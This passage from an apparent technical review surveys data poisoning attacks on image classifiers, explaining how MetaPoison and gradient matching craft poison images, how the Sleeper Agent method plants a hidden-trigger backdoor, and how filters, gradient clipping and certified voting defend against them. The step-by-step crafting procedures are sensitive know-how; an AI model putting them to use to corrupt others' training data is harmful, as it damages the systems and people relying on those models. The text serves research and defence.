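and then moves the poison images to lower the loss on the target:

P ← P − β ∇_P A(t, θ₂)

The last gradient is backpropagated through both training steps, so it shows how to change the poison images to make the network more likely to misclassify the target two steps later.

However, a victim trains on the poison images at every stage, and the best change to them at one stage can be wrong at another. Suppose the poison point in the line example is at x = 5. Moving it further out lowers the slope after the next training step if the current slope is above −0.2, but raises it if the slope is below −0.2. An attacker who considers only one stage may therefore move the point the wrong way for the rest of training.

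MetaPoison deals with this by averaging over many surrogates at different stages. The procedure, in which an epoch is one pass through the training set, is:

1. Prepare 24 surrogate networks with different random starting weights, and train them for different numbers of epochs, from none to 23.
2. Copy each network, take the two unrolled steps on the copy, and measure its loss on the target.
3. Average the 24 losses, and use the gradient of the average to adjust the poison images.
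4. Train each original network for one more epoch on clean data. If a network has passed the last epoch, give it new random weights and start it again.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the poison images have had 60 adjustments.

Restarting the networks gives them new starting weights, so the poison images can't adapt to 24 fixed sets of weights. The formula uses all the data in each training step, but in practice the attacker repeats the calculation on successive batches of 125 images until they cover the whole training set.

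Crafting 500 poison images for CIFAR-10 took about six hours on one graphics card. Huang and colleagues counted 5,760 passes through a network for each poison image, compared with 12,000 for feature collision. This comparison is too generous to their method because it leaves out the 49,500 clean images that go through the surrogate networks in the same passes. Feature collision needs only the poison image and the target.

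### Why two steps can be enough

Muñoz-González and colleagues had unrolled between 60 and 200 steps, and a full training run on CIFAR-10 would take around 100,000 steps. Huang and colleagues unroll two steps and give several reasons for stopping there.

One reason to unroll only a few training steps is that the last few can supply most of the gradient. There is a proof that, under mild conditions, the error from leaving out the earlier steps shrinks exponentially as the number of unrolled steps grows. This is true of the line example, but it may not be true of a deep network, where a poison point's effect can build up slowly. Another reason is that numerical error grows with each step the attacker goes back through, and beyond some depth it may distort the gradient more than the extra steps improve it.

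The attacker doesn't know which random starting weights the victim will use or the order in which the victim will train on the images. An exact gradient through a long run is exact only for that run, so poison images tuned to it may do nothing in another. Huang and colleagues found that images crafted on a single surrogate overfitted to it in this way, and they argue that short unrolling reduces the overfitting because it is less exact.

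Their ablations, which change or remove one part of the method at a time, support some of this. Poison images crafted with a single surrogate were ineffective even with two-step unrolling. Success rose with the number of surrogates and levelled off at about 24. Keeping the same starting weights instead of restarting the networks lowered the success rate from 60 to 51 per cent over 100 victims. Unrolling one step was clearly worse than unrolling two, and two to nine steps worked about equally well.

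In MetaPoison's ablation, unrolling 12 steps, the largest number Huang and colleagues mention, worked slightly better than unrolling two. The ablation therefore shows that two steps work nearly as well with less computation, but it doesn't show that hundreds would be worse. The comparison with Muñoz-González and colleagues doesn't show this either, because their attack used one surrogate and ten poison points, and tried to lower accuracy in general. When Huang and colleagues gave MetaPoison the same indiscriminate goal, it raised the error by only a few percentage points. Some of its success in targeted attacks must therefore come from the easier goal of changing only one prediction. Researchers who wanted to lower a network's overall accuracy later returned to computing gradients through a full training run.

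The two-step calculation also predicts the final result poorly. In one run, the attacker's average loss on the target fell from about 9 to about 4 over the first 25 adjustments and then stopped improving. It never went below zero, so two steps of training on the poison images were not enough to make the surrogates misclassify the target. Victims fully trained on the same images often did misclassify it, because the small effects of each training step added up. The success rate kept rising for up to 200 adjustments, long after the loss had levelled off.

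### Results

To compare MetaPoison directly with feature collision, Huang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning experiment of Shafahi and colleagues with MetaPoison's colour changes switched off. MetaPoison succeeded every time with about 25 poison images among 50,000 (0.05 per cent), and did much better than feature collision at low poisoning ratios. It also worked without the faint copy of the target that feature collision needs. The features of the poison images did not coincide with the target's, so a defence based on detecting such collisions might miss these images.

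The harder test was to train victim networks from scratch, using six random seeds for each of ten target images per class pair. With 1 per cent of the training images poisoned, between 40 and 90 per cent of the attacks succeeded, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. On ResNet20, a widely used 20-layer network, poisoned dog images made the victim classify the target bird as a dog 72 per cent of the time. Feature collision failed at every poisoning ratio tested.

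The success rate fell most steeply as the poisoned share of the training set dropped from 1 to 0.1 per cent. Some attacks still worked at 0.01 per cent, or five images, and a single altered dog image occasionally fooled ResNet20. Overall accuracy hardly changed unless the attacker poisoned 10 per cent of the training set, which meant altering all 5,000 of CIFAR-10's dog training images.

The ratios understate the crafting involved, because the researchers altered 5,000 images together and then put only a random subset into the training set. In a separate test with one target bird, 500 images chosen from a set of 5,000 worked better than 500 crafted on their own. The researchers suggest that the larger set may make the search easier. The result helps an attacker who can't be sure which images the victim will collect, though the attacker has to prepare ten times as many.

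Chance also affects whether a given victim is fooled. In the same test, the researchers crafted six sets of 500 poisoned dog images from different random seeds and trained 300 victims on each. All six sets fooled about half of their victims, so the outcome depended on the randomness in each victim's training rather than on the crafting seed.

Huang and colleagues plotted the features of the poison images in each layer of one victim network. The poisoned dog images lay among the birds in the early layers and joined the other dogs only in the last layer, and the target bird moved with them. They suggest that the poison images take on features of the target at several levels, from edges and patches of colour to whole shapes, so the network can't easily separate them from it. This explanation is based on the plots and has not been tested.

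The attacker can choose almost any loss, so the same method serves other goals. In one variant, the poison images come from the target's own class and cause the model to assign the target to a different class, much as people might alter their own photographs to avoid recognition later. This succeeded 100 per cent of the time for birds and 95 per cent for airplanes, but the attacker altered every training image in the class, or 10 per cent of the training set. In another variant, the attacker spread the same number of poison images over all ten classes and made victim models give a bird the attacker's chosen label 40 to 50 per cent of the time.

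### Transfer to other networks and to Google's service

An attacker rarely knows the victim's architecture. Huang and colleagues crafted poison images on each of three architectures and tested them on the others. Images crafted on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time on the other two. Images crafted on VGG13, an older design, did much worse against ResNet20. The researchers suggest this may be because VGG13 lacks batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values passing between layers. An attacker can compensate by crafting images on the architecture that transfers best.

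They also tested Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a classifier on data the customer uploads and hides the architecture and training procedure. They uploaded CIFAR-10 with poisoned dogs crafted on ResNet20 and had the service train 20 models, two for each of ten target birds. At a poisoning ratio of 0.5 per cent, more than 15 per cent of the attacks succeeded, with little effect on accuracy.

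Huang and colleagues present this as evidence of a threat to real-world systems. It shows that the attack can work without knowledge of the victim's model. But the success rate is based on a few models out of 20, and the attackers still knew the other 99.5 per cent of the training data. Someone who plants images on the web for others to collect would know much less about the training data.

### Training settings, class pairs and targets

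By default, the victim networks were trained without data augmentation (random flips and crops) or weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Nearly everyone who trains an image classifier uses both. Without them, the ResNet20 victims fitted the training set perfectly but were only about 80 per cent accurate on other images, whether or not the data were poisoned. A network that memorises its training images may be easier to fool with a few altered ones. Anyone who got such low accuracy would also probably have changed the training procedure.

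Huang and colleagues tested their poisoned dog images on victim models trained with data augmentation. The success rate fell, but not substantially, which surprised them because a crop or flip changes an image much more than the poisoning does. The test covered one small architecture and one pair of classes.

Most of the experiments used dog images to attack bird images or frog images to attack airplane images, following Shafahi and colleagues. To check whether these pairs were unusually easy, Huang and colleagues tried every pair of classes. Attacks succeeded for all of them, and the two usual pairs were close to average. Trucks were the hardest targets and frogs the easiest. To save time, they used only a tenth of CIFAR-10 and a poisoning ratio of 10 per cent, with ten victims for each pair. The results therefore show which pairs are easier, but not how often attacks would succeed at a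 realistic ratio.

The choice of target mattered more than the choice of classes. Among 20 airplane images attacked with poisoned frog images, some were far easier to misclassify than others. An average success rate over ten targets is therefore imprecise. An attacker who can choose among several targets could do better than the average, while one who needs a particular image misclassified might have little chance.

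Schwarzschild and colleagues did not include MetaPoison in the results of their common benchmark. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), several of whom helped create MetaPoison, report the most informative later test of it in *Witches' Brew*. They ran the original code on ten randomly chosen combinations of class pair and target, poisoning 1 per cent of the images, and trained eight victim models for each with data augmentation and weight decay. MetaPoison succeeded 35 per cent of the time against a small convolutional network and 42.5 per cent against ResNet-18, with standard errors of 11 and 8 percentage points.

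These rates are near the bottom of the original range of 40 to 90 per cent. However, Geiping and colleagues were introducing a rival attack, and they ran MetaPoison under conditions it hadn't been tuned for. They allowed pixel changes of up to 16 levels, whereas MetaPoison's settings were meant for changes of up to 8 together with the colour shifts. They acknowledge that better settings might have helped.

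*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) reports a higher success rate for MetaPoison, 69.5 per cent, against undefended networks trained from scratch, whose accuracy was 86 per cent. The paper's defence, which trains the network on poison images crafted for the purpose, cut the success rate to 10 per cent, but accuracy fell to 81 per cent and training took more than four times as long. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) report in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* that stronger augmentation, such as blending pairs of training images, can greatly weaken poisoning attacks without lowering accuracy.

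The computation MetaPoison required proved a more lasting limit than its success rate. Geiping and colleagues estimated that one attack took as much computation as almost 8,900 epochs of ordinary training, counting the clean images as well as the poisoned ones. This is feasible for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, which has more than a million larger images, they estimated that the same attack on a ResNet-18 would take over 500 days on one graphics card. They set out to find an objective that needed no unrolling.

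## 2020 onwards: gradient matching, common tests and defences

Geiping and colleagues built a clean-label attack known as gradient matching, in which the attacker can't mislabel images. Instead, the attacker alters images other than the target so that they push the network's parameters in the same direction as the target would if it were in the training set with the wrong label. The network can then learn to misclassify the target. Gradient matching made targeted attacks on ImageNet computationally practical. Around the same time, other researchers tested earlier attacks under common conditions and found that many success rates fell sharply.

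### How gradient matching works

Write a for the gradient of the loss on the target image with the label the attacker wants, and g for the sum of the gradients of the poison images with their own, correct labels. Both are gradients with respect to the network's parameters. The attacker alters the poison images to minimise

1 − (a·g) / (‖a‖ ‖g‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Geiping and colleagues match only the direction because gradient sizes change too much during training for any set of images to match them at every stage. However, they found that matching both size and direction worked better for small, thin networks.

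The attack on an image classifier runs as follows:

1. Take a network already trained on clean data and keep its parameters fixed.
2. Choose some training images from the class that the target should end up in, and add small random changes to them.
3. Compute the objective and its derivative with respect to every pixel of these images, adjust the pixels, and move any that have crossed the permitted limit back to it.
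4. Repeat step 3 250 times.
5. Run the search from eight different random starts and keep the images with the lowest objective.

No training takes place inside this loop, so the attacker has nothing to unroll. Instead, the product a·g estimates the effect of a single training step. If the victim takes a gradient descent step of size α on the poison images, the attacker's loss changes by about −α(a·g). Gradient matching is therefore close to unrolling one step and ignoring the size of its effect. In MetaPoison, Huang and colleagues had found that unrolling one step worked clearly worse than unrolling two, so the objective alone may not explain why gradient matching works so well.

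Gradient matching is also related to feature collision. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, point out that when the victim trains only a linear layer on frozen features, each image's gradient is proportional to its features, so images with features like the target's also have gradients like the target's. Gradient matching extends this to every layer, which is why it can work against a victim that trains the whole network.

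### What the argument assumes

Geiping and colleagues prove that if the training gradient always has a positive cosine similarity with the gradient of the attacker's loss, and the steps are small enough, every training step lowers the attacker's loss. If the similarity also stays above some fixed positive value, the gradient of the attacker's loss shrinks to zero as training continues. The victim's model then ends at a stationary point of the attacker's loss, even though it was trained to minimise only the training loss. This does not prove that the network misclassifies the target, since the attacker's loss can still be high at such a point.

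The proof concerns the gradient of the whole training loss, but the attacker aligns only the poison images' part of it. In the line example, suppose the attacker wants the line to predict 0 at input 1. The attacker's loss is then ½w², and its gradient is w. A poison point at x = 2 has gradient 4w + 4. Both gradients are positive whenever the slope w is above zero, so they match perfectly, since with one parameter the cosine can only be 1 or −1.

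The full training gradient is 9w − 1, so training converges to a slope of w = 1/9, where the clean points balance the poison point. If training starts at w = 1, the slope falls and the attacker's loss falls with it, but the prediction never reaches 0. If training starts at w = 0, the slope rises and so does the attacker's loss, even though the poison point's gradient matches the gradient of the attacker's loss perfectly along the way.

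The condition on the step size also needs correcting. The attacker's loss is certain to fall if the step size is below

2 × cosine × ‖a‖ / (M × ‖training gradient‖)

where M is the fastest rate at which a can change. The paper prints the ratio of the two gradients upside down. In the line example at w = 0.2, M is 1, the attacker's gradient is 0.2 and the training gradient is 0.8, so the step must be below 0.5. The printed condition would allow any step below 4, but a step of 1 takes the slope to −0.6 and makes the attacker's loss nine times as large.

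Geiping and colleagues acknowledge that their strongest assumption is that the gradients stay aligned throughout training, even though the attacker has aligned them for only one set of parameters. To check this, they measured the cosine between the attacker's gradient and the gradient of each training batch, which includes clean images. Early in training, the cosine was positive even for a network trained on clean data. Later it turned negative for the clean network but stayed positive for the poisoned one. This supports the assumption for the networks they measured, but it does not establish that alignment will persist in others.

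### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Geiping and colleagues tested gradient matching on CIFAR-10 under the same conditions as MetaPoison, poisoning 1 per cent of the training images and changing each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels. Against ResNet-18, gradient matching succeeded 90 per cent of the time and MetaPoison 42.5 per cent. When they replaced only the objective in their method, the rate fell to 4 per cent with bullseye polytope's objective and 1 per cent with feature collision's. The gap was smaller on a six-layer network with changes of up to 32 levels, where gradient matching reached 86 per cent, bullseye polytope 79 per cent and feature collision 53 per cent.

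Data augmentation greatly weakened the simplest version of the attack, which succeeded every time against victims that did not use augmentation but only 32.5 per cent of the time against those that did. Geiping and colleagues therefore randomly shifted, cropped and flipped the poison images before each step of the search, and differentiated through these operations. This raised the success rate against victims that used augmentation to 91 per cent.

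Gradient matching needs far less computation than MetaPoison because each step involves only the poison images and one fixed network. Geiping and colleagues estimate that crafting the poisons takes about as much computation as one epoch of ordinary training, compared with nearly 8,900 epochs for MetaPoison. On ImageNet, crafting took less than four hours on one graphics card, compared with an estimated 500 days for MetaPoison. The gradient matching figures exclude training the initial clean network, but an attacker can download one for ImageNet.

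The attack fooled a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on ImageNet 80 per cent of the time, with 0.05 per cent of the training images poisoned and no pixel changed by more than 8 levels. All the poison images come from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a ratio of 0.05 per cent means altering about half of the images in that class. Geiping and colleagues used 0.1 per cent in several other tests, which means altering nearly all of them.

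They also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's AutoML service, with pixel values in 0.1 per cent of the images altered by up to 32 levels. The attacker's label was among the model's five most likely answers in all five runs, but came first in only one. The test used a single target, so it gives little evidence of how often such attacks would succeed.

### Gradient matching for backdoors

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) used gradient matching to plant a backdoor without putting the trigger in any image the victim trains on. For example, an attacker might want the victim to classify any dog as a cat when the image contains a small coloured patch. The attacker adds the patch to training images of dogs, labels them "cat", and computes their average gradient, rather than the gradient for a single target. The attacker then alters images of cats to match this average. On CIFAR-10,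 with 1 per cent of the images poisoned, this basic version fooled ResNet-18 on 34 per cent of patched test images. Poisoning the images with the largest gradients, and retraining the surrogate on the poison images four times during crafting, raised the rate to 85 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 92 per cent. The rate was 25 per cent with only 0.1 per cent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, and 44 per cent with 0.05 per cent of ImageNet poisoned. Poison images crafted on a single ResNet-18 fooled other architectures on only about 30 per cent of patched images.

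### Testing attacks under the same conditions

Before 2020, research groups tested their attacks under different conditions. Schwarzschild and colleagues compared the original experiments for feature collision, the convex polytope attack and two clean-label backdoor attacks, and found that they differed in architecture, optimiser and limits on pixel changes. The feature collision experiments mostly used poisoned frog images to attack airplane images, while the convex polytope experiments only used poisoned ship images to attack frog images. The fine-tuning images also came from the dataset used to train the feature extractor, whereas a real victim usually fine-tunes on new data.

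Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced each attack in roughly its original setting, with random classes and 100 trials, and then changed one part of the setting at a time. The table gives the success rates in per cent for the two attacks that use no trigger. Most standard errors are between 3 and 5 points. Adam and SGD are two common optimisers, and normalising the data means rescaling the pixel values.

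| Setting | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 92 | 88 |
| Data normalised and augmented, Adam | 42 | 37 |
| Data normalised and augmented, SGD | 51 | 12 |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 levels | 7 | 80 |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4 | 88 (already used) |
| Feature extractor trained on a different dataset | 16 | 100 |
| Victim's architecture unknown to the attacker | 4 | 16 |
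| Target image flipped left to right | 7 | 40 |

Normalising and augmenting the data roughly halved both rates, even without a change of optimiser. The paper concludes that models trained with SGD are much harder to poison, but its figures support this only for the convex polytope attack. The main text gives that attack's rate with SGD as 19 per cent, while the appendix gives 12 per cent. Feature collision did slightly better with SGD than with Adam, though the difference could be due to chance. With SGD and augmentation, the success rates of the two backdoor attacks fell from 86 to 1 per cent and from 69 to 11 per cent.

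The drop for flipped targets matters for attacks on physical objects, because an attacker who wants a camera system to misclassify a particular car can't know exactly how the car will look in the image. If mirroring the target image defeats most attacks, a different angle or different lighting may defeat them too.

Dataset size also affected the results, even at a fixed poisoning ratio. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the ratio at 1 per cent while increasing the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100 to 26 per cent, while that of feature collision rose from 46 to 78 per cent. The ratio alone therefore does not show how hard an attack is, and comparisons between papers that used different amounts of data can mislead about which attack is stronger.

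The benchmark tests every attack on the same randomly chosen targets and classes, and limits pixel changes to 8 levels. In one part, the victim uses features learned from a different dataset and trains only the last layer, on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images of which 25 are poisoned. In the other, the victim trains a network from scratch on all of CIFAR-10, with 500 poison images. The benchmark also includes similar tests on TinyImageNet.

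Bullseye polytope succeeded 85 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 when the attacker knew the feature extractor, but no attack succeeded more than 10 per cent of the time when the attacker did not know it. When models were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, gradient matching succeeded 26 per cent of the time on average across three architectures, and no other attack exceeded 3 per cent. On TinyImageNet, bullseye polytope succeeded 44 per cent of the time and gradient matching 32 per cent, but with only 25 trials the difference could be due to chance.

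Gradient matching held up better on the benchmark than the earlier attacks, but its success rate also fell. Against ResNet-18 it succeeded 45 per cent of the time, half the rate in its own paper, where the attacker could change pixels by twice as much. Images crafted on ResNet-18 succeeded only 8 per cent of the time against VGG11. Geiping and colleagues raised that to 35 per cent by crafting on six surrogates, two for each of the three architectures, though the attacker then has to guess which architectures to include.

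Schwarzschild and colleagues also looked at how many images one attacker might control. They searched Google Images for the names of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source of dog images supplied 14, and no source supplied ten or more in any other class. An attacker with one website might therefore control a tenth of a class, which matches the share in the CIFAR-10 tests but is far below the share that gradient matching used on ImageNet.

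### Filtering out poison images

Researchers have evaluated most defences for deep networks only by measuring how often known attacks still succeed, so an attack designed with the defence in mind may do better. Filters are especially vulnerable to such attacks because an attacker can add whatever the filter measures to the crafting objective, as Koh, Steinhardt and Liang had done with filters for linear models. Geiping and colleagues found that older filters, which look for unusual features, did little better than guessing against gradient matching, even when the attack was not adapted to evade them.

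Yang and colleagues based a filter called EPIC on gradients. They looked for the smallest set of poison images that could make an attack succeed on its own. Gradient matching against a network trained from scratch needed only 8 per cent of the poison images, while an attack on a frozen feature extractor needed about 90 per cent. They argue that a small change to an image can rarely reproduce the gradient of a whole network because that gradient has so many components. The few images that come close move away from their own class along different paths during training, so their gradients become isolated.

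At intervals during training, EPIC picks representative images for each class so that every other image has a gradient close to one of theirs. It assigns each image to its nearest representative and drops any representative with no other image assigned to it. Yang and colleagues prove that training on the remaining images is similar to training on the full data. This guarantee concerns the model's quality and can't show that the attack fails, because the full data includes the poison images.

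Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested EPIC alongside other filters and their own. SAGE assumes that someone has already verified a few training images, some as clean and some as poisoned. In the main tests on CIFAR-10 there are 22: two clean images from each class and two poison images. A separate network, trained on a different dataset to place similar images close together, compares every other training image with these 22. The filter then computes

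score = Σ exp(τ sⱼ) gⱼ / Σ exp(τ sⱼ)

where sⱼ is the image's similarity to verified image j, gⱼ is 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how much the closest matches dominate. SAGE removes the image if the score is at least 0.5. With only 22 examples, a trained classifier would probably just memorise them, so SAGE fits no parameters to them.

The table shows results for gradient matching on CIFAR-10, with 500 poison images, pixel changes of up to 16 levels and a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. Deep k-NN removes images whose labels disagree with those of their nearest neighbours. Meta-Sift ranks images by how likely they are to be clean, and Han and colleagues discarded the 1,000 ranked least likely.

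| Filter | Attack success (%) | Accuracy (%) | Images removed | Poison images among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 94.9 | 0 | 0 |
| SAGE | 5 | 89.9 | 897 | 480 |
| EPIC | 5 | 87.9 | 20,174 | 60 |
| Deep k-NN | 10 | 90.1 | 225 | 39 |
| Meta-Sift | 40 | 89.5 | 1,000 | 51 |

SAGE found nearly all the poison images. EPIC discarded 40 per cent of the training set but only 12 per cent of the poison images, fewer than random removal would have caught. It may still have removed the few that made the attack work, as Yang and colleagues' account would predict.

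The low success rates may have another explanation. Deep k-NN removed less than half a per cent of the images, yet accuracy fell by almost five points, far more than such a small loss of data should cause. Training probably differed in some other way between the defended and undefended runs, and that difference may have weakened the attack. Settling this would require training a victim in the same way as the defended one, but with the same number of images removed at random.

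SAGE was less effective in other tests. On TinyImageNet it found half of the poison images and cut the success rate of bullseye polytope from 30 to 10 per cent, while EPIC left the rate unchanged. Against four clean-label backdoor attacks, SAGE lowered success rates from 90 per cent or more to between 13 and 46 per cent. The verified images must also cover the classes evenly. When Han and colleagues chose the verified clean images at random, SAGE removed some 1,500 to 2,200 clean images from the training data instead of about 200.

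The main difficulty is finding verified poison images. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86 per cent of images poisoned by small changes to their features. They suggest that a forensic investigation could supply a few confirmed cases, but a victim with no reason to suspect an attack would not begin one.

### Training on home-made poison images

The defender can also craft poison images during training and teach the network to resist them. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* adapts this from adversarial training, which counters evasion attacks by training a network on altered inputs with the correct labels. The defender splits each training batch at random into images to poison and targets, then gives all the targets the same wrong label, the one most common among the images to poison. The defender then runs a few steps of an attack such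 as gradient matching and trains the network on both groups with their true labels.

The defender takes five steps per batch to craft poisoned images, while the attacker takes 250. Five can be enough because the defender crafts the images on the network being trained, whereas the attacker has only a surrogate. The defender does not need clean data or knowledge of the real target, but must choose in advance how large a change to the images to train against.

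As the earlier results for MetaPoison showed, this defence lowers attack success considerably, but it also reduces accuracy by about five points and makes training take several times as long. The paper tests the defence against attackers who know about it, which is a harder test than most filters have faced. However, the evidence is experimental and does not rule out a stronger attack.

Mixup, an augmentation that blends pairs of training images, is a special case of this defence. It protects against an attacker who superimposes a faint copy of the target on other images, which may explain why it works less well against attacks that don't resemble blending. When Souri and colleagues tried mixup against their backdoor attack, it hardly changed accuracy, but the attack still succeeded on 70 per cent of patched images.

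### Clipping gradients and adding noise

A poison image can affect the network only through its gradient, so the victim can limit the damage by limiting gradients. Clipping scales down each example's gradient if it exceeds a set length. The victim can also add random noise to the total, which hides small differences between training sets. Clipping with enough noise is differentially private training, a method developed to keep models from revealing individual records.

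*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) tested gradient clipping and added noise separately against targeted attacks on three small models. Tight clipping alone greatly reduced the success of attacks that used a single poison point. Adding noise made the models less useful.

Gradient matching is harder to stop in this way because it spreads its effect over hundreds of images. Geiping and colleagues had to give up more than 20 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 to bring the attack's success rate below 15 per cent. For Sleeper Agent, the success rate fell from 85 to 13 per cent, but accuracy also fell from 92 to 70 per cent.

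Differential privacy formally guarantees that changing a few training examples can change the probability of any training outcome only by a limited factor. This guarantee weakens as the number of poison points grows, so a setting that stops an attack in an experiment may guarantee very little against hundreds of poison points. Clipping gradients without adding noise gives no such guarantee.

### Certificates

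A certificate is a proof that no attacker who stays within stated limits can change a given prediction. Most certificates for deep networks rely on voting. In the simplest scheme, the victim divides the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes the majority answer. One altered example can affect only one model, so it can move at most one vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If the winner leads by 21 votes, altering ten examples in any way can't change the answer.

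The line example has a similar defence. Fitting a separate line to each of the three points gives slopes of 1, 1 and −2/x. The median slope is 1 for any positive x, so the attacker can't change it by moving the poison point further out.

Instead of dividing the data, the victim can train each model on a random sample. Suppose the attacker has altered m of n training images and each model trains on k images drawn at random with replacement. The share of models that see no altered image is then, on average,

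(1 − m/n)^k

With 50,000 images, ten of them altered, and 500 images per model, 90 per cent of the models see no altered image. The attacker can influence only the other 10 per cent, so a prediction is safe if the winning class leads by more than 20 per cent of the votes. For 50 altered images, the required lead is 79 per cent. For 500, the number in most of the CIFAR-10 tests, nearly every model sees an altered image and there is no guarantee. Training each model on only 50 images would bring the required lead back to 79 per cent, but would make each model very inaccurate. More precise calculations give better limits, but the victim still has to give up some accuracy for protection.

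This argument holds even if the attacker changes an image completely. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, use the fact that clean-label attackers make only small changes. Their victim adds random noise to the sampled images, which makes an altered image hard to tell apart from its original. Even the models trained on altered images then vote much as they would have if trained on the originals. The victim can also add noise to the labels and to the test image, which extends the certificate to attackers who change those.

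Rose and Oprea obtain the certificate by bounding how much the attack can change the probability distribution of the noisy, sampled data. They express this change as an f-divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, and calculate the bound from the number of altered examples and the size of the changes. They then find the worst split of votes that the bound allows, and certify the prediction if the original winner would still lead.

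Earlier certificates needed a new derivation for each type of noise and attacker. This framework instead combines separately calculated limits, and it reproduces several earlier certificates exactly. It covers attackers who alter existing examples but not those who add or delete them. A certificate also guarantees only that the prediction won't change, which is of little use if the voting models were wrong before the attack.

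## 2021 onwards: perturbing a whole training set with kernel approximations

Most attacks on image classifiers up to 2020 altered a small share of the training set to change one prediction. In 2021 several groups instead altered every training image, so slightly that people would hardly notice, and tried to make any network trained on the images do badly on ordinary test data. These are indiscriminate clean-label attacks with a poisoning ratio of up to 100 per cent.

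An outsider can rarely alter a whole training set, but the owner of the data can. *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Yuan and Wu, 2021) gives the example of healthcare and music streaming services that don't want others to train models on their data. The attacker is therefore often someone protecting data, and the victim is whoever collects it without permission. The owner doesn't know which model the collector will train and can't change the images after publishing them, while the collector can keep trying different countermeasures.

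The owner faces the usual bilevel problem, and for a deep network each step of the search would require backpropagating through an entire training run. Yuan and Wu avoided this by replacing the network with a model whose predictions after training can be computed from a formula.

### The neural tangent kernel

Write f(x, θ) for a network's output on input x, and θ₀ for its random starting parameters. If training moves the parameters only a little, then

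f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + g(x)·(θ − θ₀)

where g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters, taken at θ₀. The right-hand side is linear in θ, so the network behaves like a linear regression whose features are the entries of g(x). As with support vector machines, training and prediction need only the dot products of these features:

K(x, z) = g(x)·g(z)

This is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on z changes the output on x. In the line example, the output is wx and its derivative with respect to w is x, so the kernel is xz.

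The more units a network has in each layer, the less any one parameter has to move to fit the data, and the better the kernel approximation becomes. The approximation is exact for infinitely wide networks trained in infinitely small steps, as *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) explains. The kernel then depends on the architecture but not on the random starting parameters. Real networks have finite width, and their kernels change during training. Loo, Hasani and colleagues study this change in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*.

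### Differentiating the formula

Leaving out the network's starting outputs, kernel ridge regression with penalty strength λ gives these predictions on a set of test inputs:

p = Kₜ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

Here K holds the kernel values between all pairs of training examples, Kₜ holds those between test and training examples, y holds the training labels, and I is the identity matrix. Changing a training image changes K and Kₜ, and the formula then gives the new predictions without a training loop.

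Write α for (K + λI)⁻¹ y, which gives each training example a weight. If the attacker moves one feature of one training example, and a prime marks the derivative with respect to that feature, then

p′ = Kₜ′ α − Kₜ (K + λI)⁻¹ K′ α

The first term is the direct effect of making the example more or less similar to the test inputs. The second arises because the example's similarity to the other training examples also changes, which changes the weights. To get the hypergradient, let a be the derivative of the attacker's objective A with respect to the predictions, and solve (K + λI) v = Kₜᵀ a for v. Then

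A′ = aᵀ Kₜ′ α − vᵀ K′ α

One solution for α and one for v serve every pixel of every training image.

The line example can be used to check this. With λ = 1 and the poison point at x = 2, the training features are 1, 2 and 2, the labels are 1, 2 and −2, and the weights α are 0.9, 1.8 and −2.2. For a test input of 1, moving the poison point changes the prediction at a rate of −2.2 directly and +1.96 through the weights, for a total of −0.24. Differentiating the earlier formula for the penalized slope, (5 − 2x)/(5 + x² + λ), also gives −0.24.

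### Neural tangent generalization attacks

Yuan and Wu use a version of the formula that stops training at time t instead of adding a penalty:

p(t) = Kₜ K⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηKt)) y

where η is the step size. With the poison point at x = 2 and no penalty, the slope in the line example becomes (1 − e^(−9ηt))/9, which rises from 0 towards 1/9. The choice of t matters because victims usually stop training early, so perturbations designed for an infinitely long run may take effect too late.

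The attacker holds out 15 per cent of the images, measures the loss on them, and adjusts the rest in ten steps of gradient ascent within the permitted limit. For CIFAR-10, the kernel matrix K would have about 1.8 billion entries, so Yuan and Wu split the images into blocks of 4,000 and solve each block separately.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent for victim models whose weights the attacker did not know. DeepConfuse is an earlier attack that trains a second network to generate the perturbations. The ImageNet task has two classes, a bird and a jellyfish, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

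| Dataset | Largest change, as a share of the brightness range | Victim | Clean | DeepConfuse | Kernel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30% | Small convolutional network | 99.5 | 46.2 | 15.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3% | ResNet-18 | 91.9 | 41.1 | 33.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3% | DenseNet-121 | 92.7 | 55.0 | 37.8 |
| ImageNet, two classes | 10% | ResNet-18 | 99.8 | 92.8 | 76.4 |

The perturbations transferred well from an infinitely wide surrogate with two convolutional layers to much deeper networks of ordinary width. However, the last column shows the result for the best of several values of t, and an owner could not use the victim's test accuracy to choose t. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, values from 1 to 64 worked about equally well, but test accuracy was 53 per cent at t = 4,096 and 81 per cent with no early stopping.

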